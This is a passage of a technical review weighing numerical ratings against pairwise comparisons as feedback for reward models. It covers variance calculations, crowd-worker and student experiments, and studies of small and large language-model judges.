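With only two completions, we can calculate a usable figure for how many ratings a comparison is worth. The following calculation, which is not from Shah and colleagues, assumes many labels, normally distributed noise that is independent across labels, scores that can be any number, and two completions close in quality.

Suppose raters give n ratings, half to each completion, and each rating has noise variance s². The average for each completion has variance 2s²/n. The estimated gap is the difference between the averages, so its variance is the sum:

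$$\frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{n} = \frac{4s^2}{n}$$

Now suppose they make n comparisons instead, each with noise variance t². Completion A wins with probability Φ(g/t), where g is the gap in quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For near-equal completions this is about one half, and the observed share of wins has variance 1/(4n). Each unit of gap raises the probability by 1/(t√(2π)), or about 0.4/t. Converting a share of wins back into a gap therefore multiplies the error by t√(2π) and the variance by 2πt²:

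$$2\pi t^2 \times \frac{1}{4n} = \frac{\pi t^2}{2n}$$

The conversion works only if the developer knows t. Otherwise the comparisons give the gap as a multiple of the noise, not in points.

Suppose first that comparing has no special advantage. The rater forms an impression of each completion, as noisy as a rating, and picks the one that seems better. The noise in a comparison then comes from two impressions, so t² = 2s², and the variance of the estimated gap is πs²/n, or 3.14s²/n. Under this assumption, a comparison is worth 4/3.14 = 1.27 ratings.

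Comparisons lose that advantage when the budget limits how many completions raters can read. Raters who read n completions make only n/2 comparisons, which doubles the variance to 6.28s²/n, while n ratings still give 4s²/n. With s at 0.5 points, reading 100 completions gives a typical error of 0.10 points from ratings and 0.125 from comparisons. Comparisons are less accurate here because the rater forms an impression of both completions but records only which was better. Recording the difference between the two impressions would give the same accuracy as ratings.

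Prompts also take time to read. Someone who compares two completions reads the prompt once, but two people who rate one completion each must both read it. Under the same assumptions, comparisons take less time overall once the prompt is about 2.7 times as long as a completion. Prompts could easily be that long when the task is to summarise a document.

Comparisons also beat ratings for the same amount of reading if seeing both completions makes the rater's judgement less noisy, enough to bring t² from 2s² to below 4s²/π, or about 1.27s². In Thurstone's law, t² = 2s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the rater's impressions of the two completions, so r must be above 0.36. Thurstone suggested a correlation of zero for complex items such as handwriting, which would leave ratings ahead.

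### Adding differences between raters

So far every rater has been equally strict. Suppose instead that a different person gives each rating and that their offsets have variance v. Each rating now has variance s² + v, but the offsets cancel within a comparison:

| Budget | Variance from ratings | Variance from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| n labels, equally strict raters | 4s²/n | 3.14s²/n |
| n completions read, equally strict raters | 4s²/n | 6.28s²/n |
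| n completions read, a different rater for each label | 4(s² + v)/n | 6.28s²/n |

In the last row, comparisons are better when 4(s² + v) exceeds 6.28s², which happens when the offset variance v is more than 57% of s², the variance of the other noise. If s is 0.5 points, the break-even is a standard deviation of about 0.38 points between raters. At the standard deviation of 1 point used in the earlier examples, a comparison is worth 6.4 ratings, or 3.2 ratings for each completion read.

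This is the strongest version of the argument for comparing, and it fits thumbs-up data or a large crowd whose members each rate one or two completions, but it fits a small, steady team much less well. If one person scores both completions, the rater's offset cancels and ratings again give more information for the same amount of reading, provided that putting a number on an impression adds no noise. Estimating each rater's offset can also be enough to give ratings this advantage. If completions vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging about nine of a rater's other scores reduces the remaining offset error below the break-even point.

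The exchange rate also changes with the gap between the completions. Going back to n labels from equally strict raters, with t² = 2s², the variances are:

| Gap, in standard deviations of comparison noise | Share of comparisons the better one wins | Variance from ratings | Variance from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4s²/n | 3.1s²/n |
| 1 | 84% | 4s²/n | 4.6s²/n |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4s²/n | 15s²/n |
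| 3 | 99.9% | 4s²/n | 137s²/n |

Ratings measure a large gap in quality as accurately as a small one, provided both completions fall within the scale's range. Comparisons lose their advantage per label once the better completion wins more than about 79% of the time. A developer who needs to measure the sizes of gaps, as Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires, should therefore not rely on comparisons between very good and very bad completions.

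### What survives when every rater uses a different scale

Raters can disagree in more complicated ways than an offset. One rater's 2 might equal another's 1 while the first rater's 3 equals the second's 9, and subtracting a constant would not correct that. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that the scores still contain some information beyond their order, although many researchers had concluded that only the order was meaningful.

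In one model of rating, each rater has a private scale that always gives a better item a higher score but is otherwise arbitrary. The simplest case has two items and two raters, each randomly assigned one item to score. Neither rater scores both items, so a method that uses only the order within each rater's scores can do no better than a coin flip at picking the better item.

In the earlier example, where X has a quality of 4 and Y a quality of 3, Y scored one point higher than X when the strict rater rated X and the lenient rater rated Y. If the two raters swap completions, X gets a 5 and Y a 2. Picking the completion with the higher score is right in one case and wrong in the other, which is no better than chance.

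But the misleading difference is 1 point and the correct one is 3. Wang and Shah use this by picking the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the difference:

$$P(\text{pick the higher score}) = \frac{1 + w}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{|y_1 - y_2|}{1 + |y_1 - y_2|}$$

In the misleading case, the rule picks Y, the worse item, with probability 0.75, so it is right 25% of the time. In the other case it is right 87.5% of the time, for an average of about 56%. The same reasoning works for any increasing scales, because giving the better item to either rater can only raise that rater's score. A correct difference is therefore always larger than the misleading one it is matched with.

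Wang and Shah prove that the randomness is essential, since no fixed rule beats a coin flip for every possible pair of scales. Taking the mean or median of many ratings doesn't either, because each extra rater brings another unknown scale. They also prove that when raters each score two items and every ranking of the items is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only their order.

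This is a reason to keep the numbers, not a reason to collect ratings instead of comparisons. In the example, either rater could have identified the better completion by looking at both. The theorem also guarantees only that the scores help, not by how much, and protecting against raters who distort the scale reduces accuracy when they don't. If both raters had used the true scale, the higher score would always have been right, but Wang and Shah's rule would have followed it only 75% of the time. An ordinary regression reward model doesn't use such a rule, since squared error pulls its scores towards an average.

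Two assumptions limit the result further. Wang and Shah consider careful work such as peer review and exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. They also assume continuous scales, so a better item always gets a strictly higher score. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) removes the assumption of continuous scales. When raters choose from a few levels and each rater's cutoffs between levels are unknown, producing a fine-grained ranking takes more ratings than comparisons, even if the raters make no random errors.

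### When distorted ratings lose to comparisons

Raters may also share a distortion that averaging more ratings can't remove. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that average ratings rise with quality but not in proportion to it. In their main example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average rating is its square. Completions with qualities of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a 0.1 difference in quality becomes a 0.03 difference in average rating.

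Ji and colleagues measure how far the chosen completions fall short of the best ones. With squared ratings, this shortfall can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings, even when the data cover every completion equally. With n comparisons, it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). Halving the shortfall could therefore take 16 times as many ratings but only about four times as many comparisons. If some completions are rare in the data, a standard method that is given only the variance of the ratings may never find the best completion.

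The comparisons have an advantage built in, however. Ji and colleagues assume that they follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true qualities, with no distortion. When they give comparisons the same distortion, the result reverses. For a choice between two completions, the numbers of labels needed then satisfy:

$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

Ratings need fewer labels than comparisons whenever σ², the noise variance of a rating, is 4 or less. This condition is easy to meet because the average ratings lie between 0 and 1. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, which is twice the width of that range.

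The reversal also depends on how noisy the comparisons are. If scores can differ by at most 1, the best possible completion beats the worst only 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. Real raters would usually pick the better completion more often on such an easy pair. Neither result settles which format is better in practice, because the first assumes undistorted comparisons and the second assumes very noisy ones. Ji and colleagues infer that people distort comparisons less than ratings, because comparisons have worked well in practice. That is plausible, but the success could have other causes, including the loss used in training.

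### From estimated scores to a reward model

Most of these results assume that developers estimate each completion's quality from that completion's own labels. A reward model usually has only one or a few labels per completion and must generalise from other prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by giving two training methods the same ratings. One method fits the ratings, and the other fits the differences between ratings of completions to the same prompt.

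Ratings can include an error that depends only on the prompt. For example, raters might mark down every answer to a medical question by the same amount. If the reward model can't represent that pattern, the error bound for directly fitting the ratings includes a term that more data doesn't remove. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels this shared error, which agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation of why losses based on differences did better in their experiments.

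For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, Lee and colleagues find that either fitting the ratings directly or fitting the differences between them can work better. Taking differences removes the error tied to the prompt, but it can make the estimates noisier when features vary little between completions of the same prompt. If the prompt-level error is small, fitting the ratings directly may be better. Both methods start from ratings, so a developer can try each without collecting new labels.

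### Spending the budget on both formats

The two formats are useful for different pairs, so a developer may do best by buying some of each. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines them by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. The method learns that item's score along with the others and uses it as the threshold between favourable and unfavourable ratings.

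They identify a setting in which mixing ratings and comparisons beats spending the same budget on either alone. In this setting, the order of the best items matters most, and the developer uses earlier labels to choose which top items to compare. Ratings can cheaply show which completions are near the top, but many of those may share the highest score. Comparisons can then separate them, and the developer learns the most about the gap between two completions from each comparison when the pair is close. White and colleagues suggested the same sequence for training robots.

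The imaginary item is the same for everyone, so the basic method assumes all raters are equally strict. With a large crowd, a developer would also have to estimate how strict each rater is or spend more of the budget on comparisons.

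## Whether non-expert raters judge better when they compare

Comparing cancels the difference between strict and lenient raters, but so does subtracting two scores from the same person. Any further advantage depends on whether a person's choice between two items is less noisy than the difference between their two scores. By the calculation in the last section, comparisons beat ratings for the same amount of reading if their noise is below about 80% of the noise in that difference, and only experiments can show whether it is.

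### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to accompany their theorem. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned each person either to score items or to choose between two. In one task, the scorers estimated the ages of people in photographs, while the other group picked the older of two people.

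To put the formats on an equal footing, they turned each scorer's answers to consecutive questions into a choice. If someone guessed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, that counted as picking the second person. A tie counted as half an error. These are the error rates that Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published after peer review:

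| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Comparison noise as a share of scoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which circle is bigger | 6% | 17% | 61% |
| Which note is higher | 20% | 29% | 66% |
| Which paragraph has more misspellings | 40% | 42% | 80% |
| Which person is older | 13% | 17% | 85% |
| Which two cities are further apart | 17% | 20% | 88% |
| Which search result is more relevant | 31% | 35% | – |
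| Which advertising tagline is better | 44% | 42% | – |

The same person gave both scores in each pair, so differences in strictness between raters can't explain the gap. They also gave the scores one after the other, which left little time for their standards to drift. Comparing must have helped in some other way, either because people didn't have to choose a number or because they saw the two items together.

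The last column is a rough estimate that doesn't come from the paper. It assumes that all the pairs in a task were equally far apart. For circles, the 17% error rate with scores then means that the gap was 0.95 standard deviations of the noise, and the 6% error rate with comparisons means that it was 1.55. The gap was the same in both formats, so the noise in a comparison was about 0.95/1.55 = 61% of the noise in the difference between two scores. Circles and notes fall well below the break-even of 80%. The other three tasks are close enough to 80% that rounding in the published figures, or pairs with unequal gaps, could put them on either side.

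Judging taglines is the task most like judging completions, because it is a matter of taste and persuasion. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another. Workers who guessed would disagree half the time. The tagline judges disagreed only slightly less often than that in both formats, and comparing gave them no advantage.

The 2014 version of the results favoured comparing more strongly, with lower error rates than scoring in all seven tasks. For taglines, the error rates were 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring. For distances, the error rate for scoring was 46%, compared with 20% in the later version. Anyone who relies on the older figures will greatly overestimate the benefit of comparing distances.

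Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers and checked the resulting order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparisons scored 0.51 for notes and 0.28 for misspellings, while ratings scored 0.30 and 0.13. But the two formats did equally well at recovering the relative numbers of misspellings. This fits the theory that comparisons are better at finding the order of items than the sizes of the gaps between them.

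The pooled result for distances looks even better for comparisons, with a tau of 0.55 against 0.085 for scores, but it is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the old error rate for scored distances. The pooled figures stayed the same when that error rate changed.

The scorers in these tasks had some reference point, since they judged between 8 and 25 items in a row and could remember the earlier ones. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up once hasn't judged a series of items, so the experiments may understate how much comparing would help that user.

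### Choosing the best and worst of four

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the ratings, workers placed each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4, with example words at both ends and in the middle. For best–worst scaling, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative.

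A worker who picks the best and worst of four terms settles the order of five of the six pairs. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. A term's final score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

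Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 answers in each format, or 20 for every term. They split the answers at random into halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

Three best–worst answers per term are 70% fewer than ten ratings, but each answer requires reading four terms. That makes 12 readings per term, compared with ten for ratings. Best–worst answers still save time with single words, which take almost no time to read. With page-long completions, reading would take up most of the raters' time, and the saving could disappear.

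The correlation of 0.98 is also hard to interpret because both halves contained the same groups of four. A term grouped by chance with three very positive words would rarely win in either half, so its two scores would be similar but both too low. Even if all workers always agreed about which term was more positive, about a tenth of the variation in scores would come from the chance makeup of the groups, assuming each term appeared in eight random groups. Scores based on new groups would then correlate at about 0.90. A statistical model could remove much of the error that simple counting leaves by accounting for how positive the other terms in each group are.

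This also affects the most striking result, which is for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong". For these, the two halves correlated at 0.79 with best–worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. The phrases are probably close together in quality, so shared luck could account for more of the differences between their scores. Still, people clearly had trouble rating them, since workers' ratings of the same phrase had a standard deviation of 1.17 points, compared with 0.81 for all terms.

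Kiritchenko and Mohammad give clearer evidence that a worker's ratings drift. They showed workers 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the worker changed the rating, and the average change was 1.27 points. Changes became more common as the interval grew. The example words on the scale didn't prevent this, so a few fixed examples may not be enough to keep a rater's standard steady. The paper doesn't report the same test for best–worst choices, so we don't know how much steadier those are.

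### Students judging language-model answers

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared the two formats on completions. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, each with two completions, and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. Each student judged the completions to 40 prompts in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they rated single completions from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both completions, chose A, B or neither, and marked whether the winner was a little or much better. Two students judged each item.

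Dsouza and Kovatchev then turned the ratings into preferences by subtracting one student's two scores. They measured how often two students agreed about which completion was better:

| Agreement between two students | From ratings | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, or both neutral | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Students who compared completions directly agreed exactly more often, but also contradicted each other more often. The kappa values, which correct for chance and count a full contradiction as worse than a smaller disagreement, differ by only 0.02, which could easily be chance with 720 pairs. The students' raw scores for single completions had a kappa of 0.48, but this isn't evidence that rating works better, because telling good completions from bad ones across many prompts may be easier than choosing between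 two answers to the same prompt.

The result weakens the claim that comparing always produces more consistent labels. But it doesn't cover the case where comparing should help most, when different people rate the two completions.

The students also differed from a typical crowd. They had a one-hour interactive training session, with examples covering helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, and each then judged 80 completions. Random crowd workers or chatbot users have no such training and may rate only one or two. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students had no rubric, but they had some shared experience to judge completions against.

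Agreement also doesn't show that the students were right, because two raters can both prefer a fluent answer that omits a dangerous side effect. If seeing a second answer helped only one of them notice the omission, agreement would fall even though accuracy had improved. Measuring accuracy requires completions whose correct order is known in advance, as it was for the circles and ages on Mechanical Turk.

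Each student's labels in the two formats gave exactly the same preference in only 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. Another possible explanation is that people are inconsistent whatever the format. Workers in the word-rating experiment changed 37% of their ratings without any change of format, although they had nine options instead of three. Telling these explanations apart would require students to repeat each format as well as switch between them.

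Students also disagreed about different completions depending on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' labels were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. If this held with more raters, developers couldn't rely on ratings to identify the prompts that are hard to judge by comparison. But two students per item are too few to tell whether the item was hard or one student answered carelessly.

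Combining both sets of labels left overall agreement about the same and lowered it on the items that students had found clear. Collecting both formats for every completion would therefore have doubled the work without making these labels more consistent.

### How long a comparison takes

Workers on Mechanical Turk finished every task faster when they compared than when they scored. The photograph task took a median of 31 seconds with comparisons and 70 seconds with scores. But scorers rated ten photographs separately, which works out to 7.0 seconds per rating. If the workers who compared saw the same photographs as five pairs, they spent 6.2 seconds per comparison, and most of the time saved would have come from giving fewer answers.

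Comparisons take longer when the rater has to watch or read each item in full. In White and colleagues' robot study, a comparison took about 1.6 times as long as a rating. That is less than the time for two ratings, so comparing is more attractive than a count of items suggests. At this rate, comparisons give a more accurate estimate in the same time if their noise is below about 89%, rather than 80%, of the noise in the difference between two scores.

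All five Mechanical Turk tasks with correct answers meet this looser condition, although the distance task barely does. Completions may not meet it, because neither the tagline results nor Dsouza and Kovatchev's show a clear reduction in noise.

### Comparative judgement in education

Teachers and examiners face a similar choice when they mark essays. In comparative judgement, several judges each pick the better essay in many pairs, and software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to give each essay a score. Supporters argue that this avoids the difficulty of writing a detailed rubric, that judges need little training, and that it removes differences in strictness between markers.

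Much of the evidence for the method is a statistic called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in the essays' scores is real:

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of the scores} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the reliability is 0.75. The formula overstates reliability if the error estimate is too low, which can happen when software chooses the pairs.

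Suppose every essay is equally good and the judges choose at random. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck. A program that pairs essays with similar scores to save effort will then match these lucky winners with one another. Each will win about half of its remaining comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model scores as a good record against strong opponents. They keep their high scores, and the reliability formula counts the difference as real. With random pairs, the same essays would win half their comparisons against a mixture of opponents, and their scores would move back towards the middle. High reliability is therefore weak evidence that the judges agreed when a program chooses pairs by score.

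Comparing may not be more reliable than using a rubric. When eight raters compared 22 students' written reflections on their own work, each text needed seven comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.55. Rubric scores for the same texts had a reliability of 0.56, although the two figures come from different formulas. Judges of essays and artworks find their inaccurate choices harder than their accurate ones, so asking raters how hard each comparison was could help developers find labels that need a second opinion.

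Education researchers also have a method between rating and comparing, called benchmark rating, in which a rater scores a text by comparing it with example texts. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) study it alongside comparative judgement in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*. The example texts resemble the graded examples discussed earlier, and they provide the same reference points for every text.

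### Whether novices gain more than experts

None of the experiments so far shows whether comparing helps novices more than experts. Testing that prediction requires both groups to judge the same items in both formats. Showing that novices do well when they compare isn't enough, because experts may improve just as much.

In an experiment on spoken interpreting, 20 undergraduates and 20 more experienced postgraduates, all students of interpreting, judged recordings of other students translating short speeches between English and Chinese. They first compared pairs of recordings without written criteria. Three weeks later they rated single recordings with a rubric, giving each a score from 1 to 8 for completeness, fluency and quality of language. Training took about 30 minutes for each format.

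The researchers then correlated the results with marks that the interpreters had received in an examination:

| Raters | Translation into | Comparing | Rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Postgraduates | Chinese | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Undergraduates | English | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Postgraduates | English | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Averaged over both languages, the undergraduates did 0.10 worse when they compared, and the postgraduates did 0.04 worse. This is the opposite of the prediction that novices should benefit most from comparing. With only 20 recordings in each direction, differences of this size could be due to chance.

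The rubric may explain the pattern. It listed what the undergraduates should listen for and described what each score meant, while in the comparisons they had a second recording but no criteria. Some found this difficult, and the group was more confident when using the rubric. If novices mainly lack a standard, a written one may help them more than another example does.

Comparing did worst when undergraduates judged translations into English, their second language. This fits the earlier argument that a second completion can't supply knowledge the rater lacks. A listener who isn't sure whether an English phrase sounds natural won't necessarily find out by hearing another translation. But the recordings in English were also longer, at nearly four minutes on average, and one participant said the first recording faded from memory while the second was playing. Someone reading two completions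 side by side, though, can look back at either.

Other features of the design favoured the rubric. Raters gave three scores to each recording but made only one choice for each pair, so the rubric yielded more information per judgement. All raters also did the comparisons first, so they may have been better judges by the time they used the rubric. Each comparison took about six to seven and a half minutes, roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times the estimated time for rating one recording, which is close to the ratio in the robot study.

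Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, also tested both kinds of rater, having eight novices and eight experienced raters judge 60 essays by people learning English. They compared the results with earlier rubric ratings of the same essays. They describe the reliability of comparative judgement as promising, but that doesn't show that novices gained more from comparing than experienced raters did. Using rubric ratings as the standard also favours the rubric, since a comparison that corrected a mistake in the original ratings would count as an error.

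Neither experiment tests the central claim directly, because the novices had a rubric whenever they rated items singly. A direct test would randomly assign novices and experts to rate completions without guidance, rate them with a rubric and graded examples, or compare them. If novices did poorly only when rating without guidance, their problem would be the lack of a reference point, and developers could solve it with a rubric and graded examples instead of comparisons.

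## Whether small models judge better when they compare

A judge model can score completions one at a time and then compare the same completions with no memory of having seen them, which is hard to do with people. Researchers can also repeat both tasks with models of any size.

A small judge model might well judge better when it compares two completions than when it rates one. But as with novices, the argument also requires that small models gain more from comparing than large ones do, and there is much less evidence for that.

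### Scoring two answers together

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judge models recognise answers that sound like a native speaker's. The prompts describe local situations, such as asking for a second helping at a friend's family gathering, in 47 language varieties. Strong language models wrote two answers to each prompt. At least three native speakers then saw both answers, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy, depending on the prompt.

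Eight judge models scored about 1,770 of these pairs in two ways. In one, the judge read a single answer with a rubric and gave it a score. In the other, it read both answers with the same rubric and gave each its own score. Whitehouse and colleagues never asked which answer was better. They inferred a preference from the two scores, treated equal scores as a tie, and counted how often the result matched the human one:

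| Judge | One answer in view | Both in view | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 50.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 59.1% | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 55.3% | 17.9 |
| Llama4-Scout | 42.2% | 56.3% | 14.1 |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 58.0% | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% | 17.5 |

The two small judges, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, gained an average of 13.6 points when they saw both answers, compared with 15.9 for the other six judges.

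Part of the gain could come from having fewer ties. Suppose people prefer one answer in every pair, and a judge scoring answers singly puts 40% of pairs in the right order, 20% in the wrong order and ties the rest. Tossing a coin for each tie would raise its accuracy from 40% to 60% without improving its judgement. However, the judges could still give equal scores when they saw both answers, and their individual scores also matched people's more closely. Macro-F1, here averaged over the five possible scores, rose by 12.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 9.3 for the larger judges.

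A more serious problem is that the human scores came from people who saw both answers. If a strong answer led raters to give the other answer a 3 instead of a 4, only a judge that also saw the strong answer could predict the 3. The experiment therefore somewhat favours side-by-side scoring. Removing this advantage would require scores from people who each saw only one of the two answers.

### What a rubric can replace

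If judges lacked only a reference point, a rubric should do much of the work of a second answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this by replacing the rubric with a bare list of the five scores. These are averages over the eight judges:

| Measure | Rubric | One answer in view | Both in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | No | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| Preference accuracy | Yes | 41.5% | 56.8% |
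| Macro-F1 | No | 22.3 | 35.2 |
| Macro-F1 | Yes | 26.5 | 35.9 |

The rubric helped judges score answers correctly, especially when they saw only one, but it did little to help them rank two answers correctly. Seeing both answers raised preference accuracy by 16.7 points without the rubric and by 15.3 points with it.

Graded examples had a similar effect. Showing the judge three answers with known scores raised macro-F1 by 4.1 points on average but preference accuracy by only 0.2. For Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 rose by 8.1 points while preference accuracy fell by 1.2. Rubrics and examples show a judge what the scores mean, but two answers to the same prompt often deserve the same score or adjacent ones. To rank them, the judge has to notice differences that the description of a score doesn't cover.

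The rubric didn't consistently help small judges more than larger ones. It raised Qwen3-4B's preference accuracy on single answers by 7.0 points, the most of any judge, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.6.

Whitehouse and colleagues improved the small Qwen judge further with reinforcement learning, showing it both answers together and including each pair in both orders. The judge earned one point for each exact score, half a point for a score one level off, and another point for ranking the answers correctly. Preference accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.0%, just above GPT-4.1 without this training. When the point for correct ranking was removed, accuracy fell to 51.5%, perhaps because half points for near misses encourage safe scores that often tie. Zangooei and colleagues instead used pairs to train a small judge that would later see only one completion.

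### Small judges that came close to guessing

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, gave small judges the harder task of assessing reasoning. Checking the answer isn't enough, because a language model that has already seen a problem's answer may recall it during training and invent the reasoning afterwards.

To give the judge a reference point, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and had the language model write "hinted" solutions, which tend to contain invented reasoning. The judge compared each ordinary solution with several hinted ones, and the solution's score was the share of comparisons it won. For the test, Gemini-3.1-Pro labelled solutions as good or bad:

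| Judge | Judging singly: accuracy | Comparing: AUROC | Comparing: top-ranked solution is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.9% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.2% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

AUROC is the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen good solution above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 50%. The Llama and Qwen 2.5 models barely beat chance when judging solutions one at a time. The smallest model did far better, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from judging without a reference.

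The table can't show how much comparing helped, because one column reports accuracy, which depends on where the judge puts its threshold, and the other reports AUROC, which depends only on how the judge ranks the solutions. The comparing judge also had more chances to average out its mistakes, since with eight hinted solutions, as in training, and both orders judged, each solution receives 16 judgements. A fairer test would average 16 single scores for each solution and compute the AUROC from those averages. It would also include a large judge, because this experiment can't show whether small models gain more from comparing than large ones do.

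The choice of reference seemed to matter. The judge separated good solutions from bad ones more widely when it compared each with hinted solutions than when it compared ordinary solutions with each other. Contradictory results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, also became less common. Some of this drop in contradictions follows from the method, which orders two ordinary solutions by their scores against the hinted ones instead of having the judge compare them directly.

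### Judges that give everything the same score

If Section 2's argument about rounding is right, small judges should bunch their scores together. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found extreme bunching, though not only in small models. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 141 billion parameters on counterspeech, which is replies that challenge hateful messages. Experts had rated these replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing.

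Each judge scored single replies and also compared pairs. Alali and colleagues turned the judges' single scores and the experts' ratings into preferences, then measured agreement between judges and experts with kappa. Over all models, prompts and qualities, agreement didn't differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.073 for replies to the same message).

That overall result hides large differences between models. The next table gives kappa for coherence, using replies to the same message and a prompt without examples:

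| Family | Smaller model: single scores | Smaller model: comparing | Larger model: single scores | Larger model: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8 and 70 billion) | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.181 |
| OLMo 2 (7 and 32 billion) | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.284 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion) | 0.305 | 0.192 | 0.353 | 0.245 |
| Mistral (7 and 22 billion) | −0.025 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Mixtral (47 and 141 billion) | 0.305 | 0.207 | 0.245 | 0.226 |
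| Command R (7 and 104 billion) | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.205 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 test conditions. Converting those scores into comparisons makes every pair a tie, so kappa is zero. When Command R 7B compared two replies directly, its kappa rose to 0.185, well above the 0.065 that random answers rarely exceed. It could therefore tell some good replies from bad ones, although its scores hadn't shown this. Mistral 22B's kappa rose only to 0.017, which is below that threshold.

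Among models whose single scores agreed with the experts at all, scoring completions one at a time worked better than comparing two. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the difference of 0.107 was statistically significant. The smaller Qwen and OLMo models show the same pattern. A developer can therefore check a judge's scores before running comparisons, which may help if nearly all the scores are the same but may not if they vary sensibly.

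Larger models were also better at comparing, so comparing didn't help small models catch up. In same-message pairs, the larger model in a family agreed more with the experts in 46 of 72 cases. That difference was significant, but the difference for single scores wasn't.

The labels favour single scoring here, because the experts rated replies individually and about half of the pairs were ties. In *MENLO*, the labels favour judges that see both answers. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, although their tasks and models also differ.

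Comparing also made the judges agree with one another far more than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.764 with each other when comparing replies for coherence, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.214. A panel of judge models can therefore largely agree on verdicts that experts would reject.

### Scores that change with the language

A single judge with a fixed prompt avoids the differences in strictness found among human raters only if its own strictness stays constant. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave judge models and reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations so that the content matched. The judge models' average scores still differed across languages by about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew tended to score high, and English, French and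 Italian low.

Even so, the models usually preferred the same answer in every language, with pairwise accuracy generally above 90%. Comparing two answers in the same language cancels any shift the language causes in both scores, just as comparing two answers judged by the same person cancels that person's tendency to score high or low.

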